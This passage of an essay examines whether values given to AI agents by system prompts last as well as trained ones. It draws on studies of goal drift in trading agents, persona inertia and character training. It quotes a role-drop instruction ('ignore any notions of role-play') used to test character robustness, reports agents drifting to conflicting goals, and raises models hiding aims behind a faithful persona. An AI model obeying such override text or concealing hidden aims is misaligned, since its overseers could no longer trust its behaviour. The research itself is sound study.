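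To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies and actions with meaningless text. The more of this text there was, the more the agents strayed from the goal, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be affected most. Many of these correlations were not statistically significant, but they suggest that agents continue the pattern of their past behaviour.

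This fits the role-play account well, because after 30 quarters of chasing profit, the text describes a character who chases profit, except for one sentence at the top that sets a different priority. People form habits too, and a buyer who has spent a year cutting costs may find it hard to stop. But on Frankfurt's account, someone who cares about a value would notice a habit that conflicts with it and resist the habit.

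Arike and colleagues also asked the agents at the end of each run which goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its original one, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. These self-reports largely matched the agents' behaviour. This differs from imitation because the whole character seems to have changed, including how it describes itself.

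The four models are now far behind the best ones, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was too easy even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment is more useful as a template for new tests. For example, a company could have its catering agent order on price alone for a month, tell it that the savings drive is over, and see whether it goes back to the humane menus.

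### Prompts against trained priorities

A value prompt may also conflict with the agent's default values. In the share-trading experiment, emails had more effect when they appealed to qualities that developers train into models. For example, agents drifted more when told that higher profits would help pension funds than when given a blunt demand. They also switched from pursuing profit to cutting emissions more readily than the reverse. This may reflect a default preference, although Arike and colleagues note that the messages for the two goals might not have been equally persuasive.

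System prompts may work better when they invoke a model's trained values than when they override them. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Liu and others found that system prompts helped much more with a set of three values than with a set of six. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of values. But the three values were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers train into their models, so the prompts may have encouraged what the models already tended to do. Comparing three trained values with three unfamiliar ones would separate the two explanations.

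Some default values seem hard to move with a persona. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 200 random personas, each with an age, religion, occupation, country and other details. The models then rated statements from a moral questionnaire on a six-point scale. To measure how much the answers to each group of statements varied, the researchers calculated an inertia index:

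I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if all six answers are equally common. The researchers also measured how much answers given with a persona differed from those given without one, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

| Moral concern | Inertia index | Difference from answers without a persona | Answers in the two most common options |
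|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

More than 90% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Scores for tradition were much easier to change, and in an analysis of three models the average rose from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox personas.

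Lee and colleagues conclude that prompts can't easily overwrite a model's concern for harm and fairness. But their personas didn't mention these concerns. A retired Catholic clerk and a young Hindu farmer would probably both condemn cruelty to animals, so a model that portrayed them faithfully would give the same answer for both. The researchers also argue that, since three sets of 200 personas produced almost identical averages, the pattern must come from the models. But averages over so many random personas would be similar even if each persona had a large effect.

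Prompts that state a value directly seem to have a stronger effect than personas do. When Yuan and colleagues had models endorse or reject a value, the gap between the models' resulting political opinions was slightly larger for care than for authority. If concern for harm were as fixed as the persona results suggest, care should have had the smaller effect. However, both experiments tested opinions, and a default value might be harder to change when an action would cause real harm.

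For the catering agent, this means that "You care about animals" probably agrees with the model's default opinions, even if the agent doesn't act on them when it orders lunch. A prompt that describes animals as purely a resource would have to work against those opinions. An experimenter could give each prompt to a separate agent, then send both agents equally forceful emails arguing for the other side. If the agent that values animals resisted longer, its persistence would come partly from training, and the company couldn't expect the same persistence from a prompt for a less familiar value.

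### Prompted and trained-in character

Training offers a more direct comparison, because it can give a model the same character that a prompt would. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models and 11 characters. Some characters were mainly styles of speech, such as sarcastic or poetic, while others involved values, such as a loving character with "a deep love for all living beings".

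The researchers described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model with these statements in its system prompt answered a range of questions in character, and the small model learned to favour these answers over its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 pieces about its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these too.

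To test whether a model's character would last, researchers took 500 requests and added an instruction to drop the character. One version told the model to "ignore any notions of role-play" and respond in line with its real identity. A classifier then tried to recognise the character from the response. Across eight instructions, models that had the character only from a system prompt frequently reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Characters produced by activation steering lasted better in two of the models but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most robust on average.

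In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and a trained model answered the user's follow-up, "Tell me more." The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognising the trained character in the second answer, where 1 means no mistakes.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the larger model's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
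| Also on the model's own writing | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The original model's answer pulled the partly trained models back towards the ordinary assistant, much as past trades pulled the share-trading agents towards profit. Further training made them more resistant. Maiya and colleagues didn't include prompted characters in this test, so it doesn't show how a value prompt would have compared.

A deeply learned character has been likened to the way an actor behaves offstage. But the instruction to drop the role means different things for prompted and trained models. A prompted model can comply by returning to its ordinary assistant behavior. For a trained model, the character has become the default, so it can respond "naturally" and stay in character at the same time. The result shows that later text displaces a prompted character more easily than a trained one, but not that the trained model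 cares about what its character values.

The classifier also detects how a response sounds rather than what the model chooses. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and five trained versions all declined, though each trained version did so in its own tone. A character could therefore persist through every instruction to drop it and still be only a way of talking.

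Maiya and colleagues tried to measure something closer to actual choices with a test of what they call revealed preferences. The model had to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and another model judged which one it had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character, so training clearly made their choices more similar. But the traits are mostly ways of interacting with a user, and the model gives up nothing by picking one. It would be more informative to have the models trained on the loving character order lunch at different surcharges.

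Training has some advantages for a company that wants the value to last. A judge model found the trained characters' answers more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Maiya and colleagues also report that training had little or no effect on general ability, except with a deliberately malicious character. Their results on five benchmarks broadly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with the loving character, and its score on Winogrande rose from 59.5% to 70%.

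How the trained characters were made is a problem for the sceptic. The larger model played each character from a system prompt, and the small model learned from its performance. If the small model now has the value, then repetition and storage in the weights turned a part into a value, and the two differ mainly in how long they persist. If it is still playing a part, then storage in the weights doesn't make a value the model's own, and the lack of such storage doesn't count against the prompted agent.

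Research on models' internals also makes the gap look smaller. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others, which found that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in a model's activations and that both system prompts and training can shift the model along those directions. Consistent with this, Gilg and colleagues found that several prompted personas share a preference vector with the default assistant, although the vector didn't carry over to the Qwen model they retrained.

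### What experiments can decide

An experiment could test the sceptic's claims that the part is narrow and easy to drop, because both are predictions about behaviour. It would compare three catering agents: one given a concern for animals by a value prompt, one given it by training, and one not given it at all. The experimenter would have them buy cleaning products and gifts as well as lunch, to see whether the concern extends beyond food. She would also give them a month of orders in which only price matters, and then have a user tell them to stop pretending, to see whether the concern lasts. If the prompted agent still paid extra to spare animals in all of these tests, the sceptic would have to give up both claims.

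Part of Frankfurt's standard can also be tested. The experimenter could let the agent decide whether to keep the sentence about animals, and take part of its budget if it does. But a character who cares about animals would want to keep caring about them, so an agent could give up budget to keep the sentence because it is playing that character. The facsimile problem therefore also applies to the agent's attitude to its own value.

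Whether anything behind the character could overrule it is also a factual question, but behavioural tests can't fully answer it. A model with hidden aims could play the character faithfully as long as doing so served those aims. Ruling this out would require a much better understanding of what happens inside the network.

The remaining disagreement is about what "care" means. Suppose the prompted agent passes all these tests, and researchers find no hidden aims in the model. Someone who follows Dennett would say that the agent cares about animals, because that description predicts what it does. Someone who follows Frankfurt could reply that caring requires having something at stake, and that the agent loses nothing when a hen suffers. Both would expect the agent to place the same orders in every situation, so watching it order more lunches could not settle the question.
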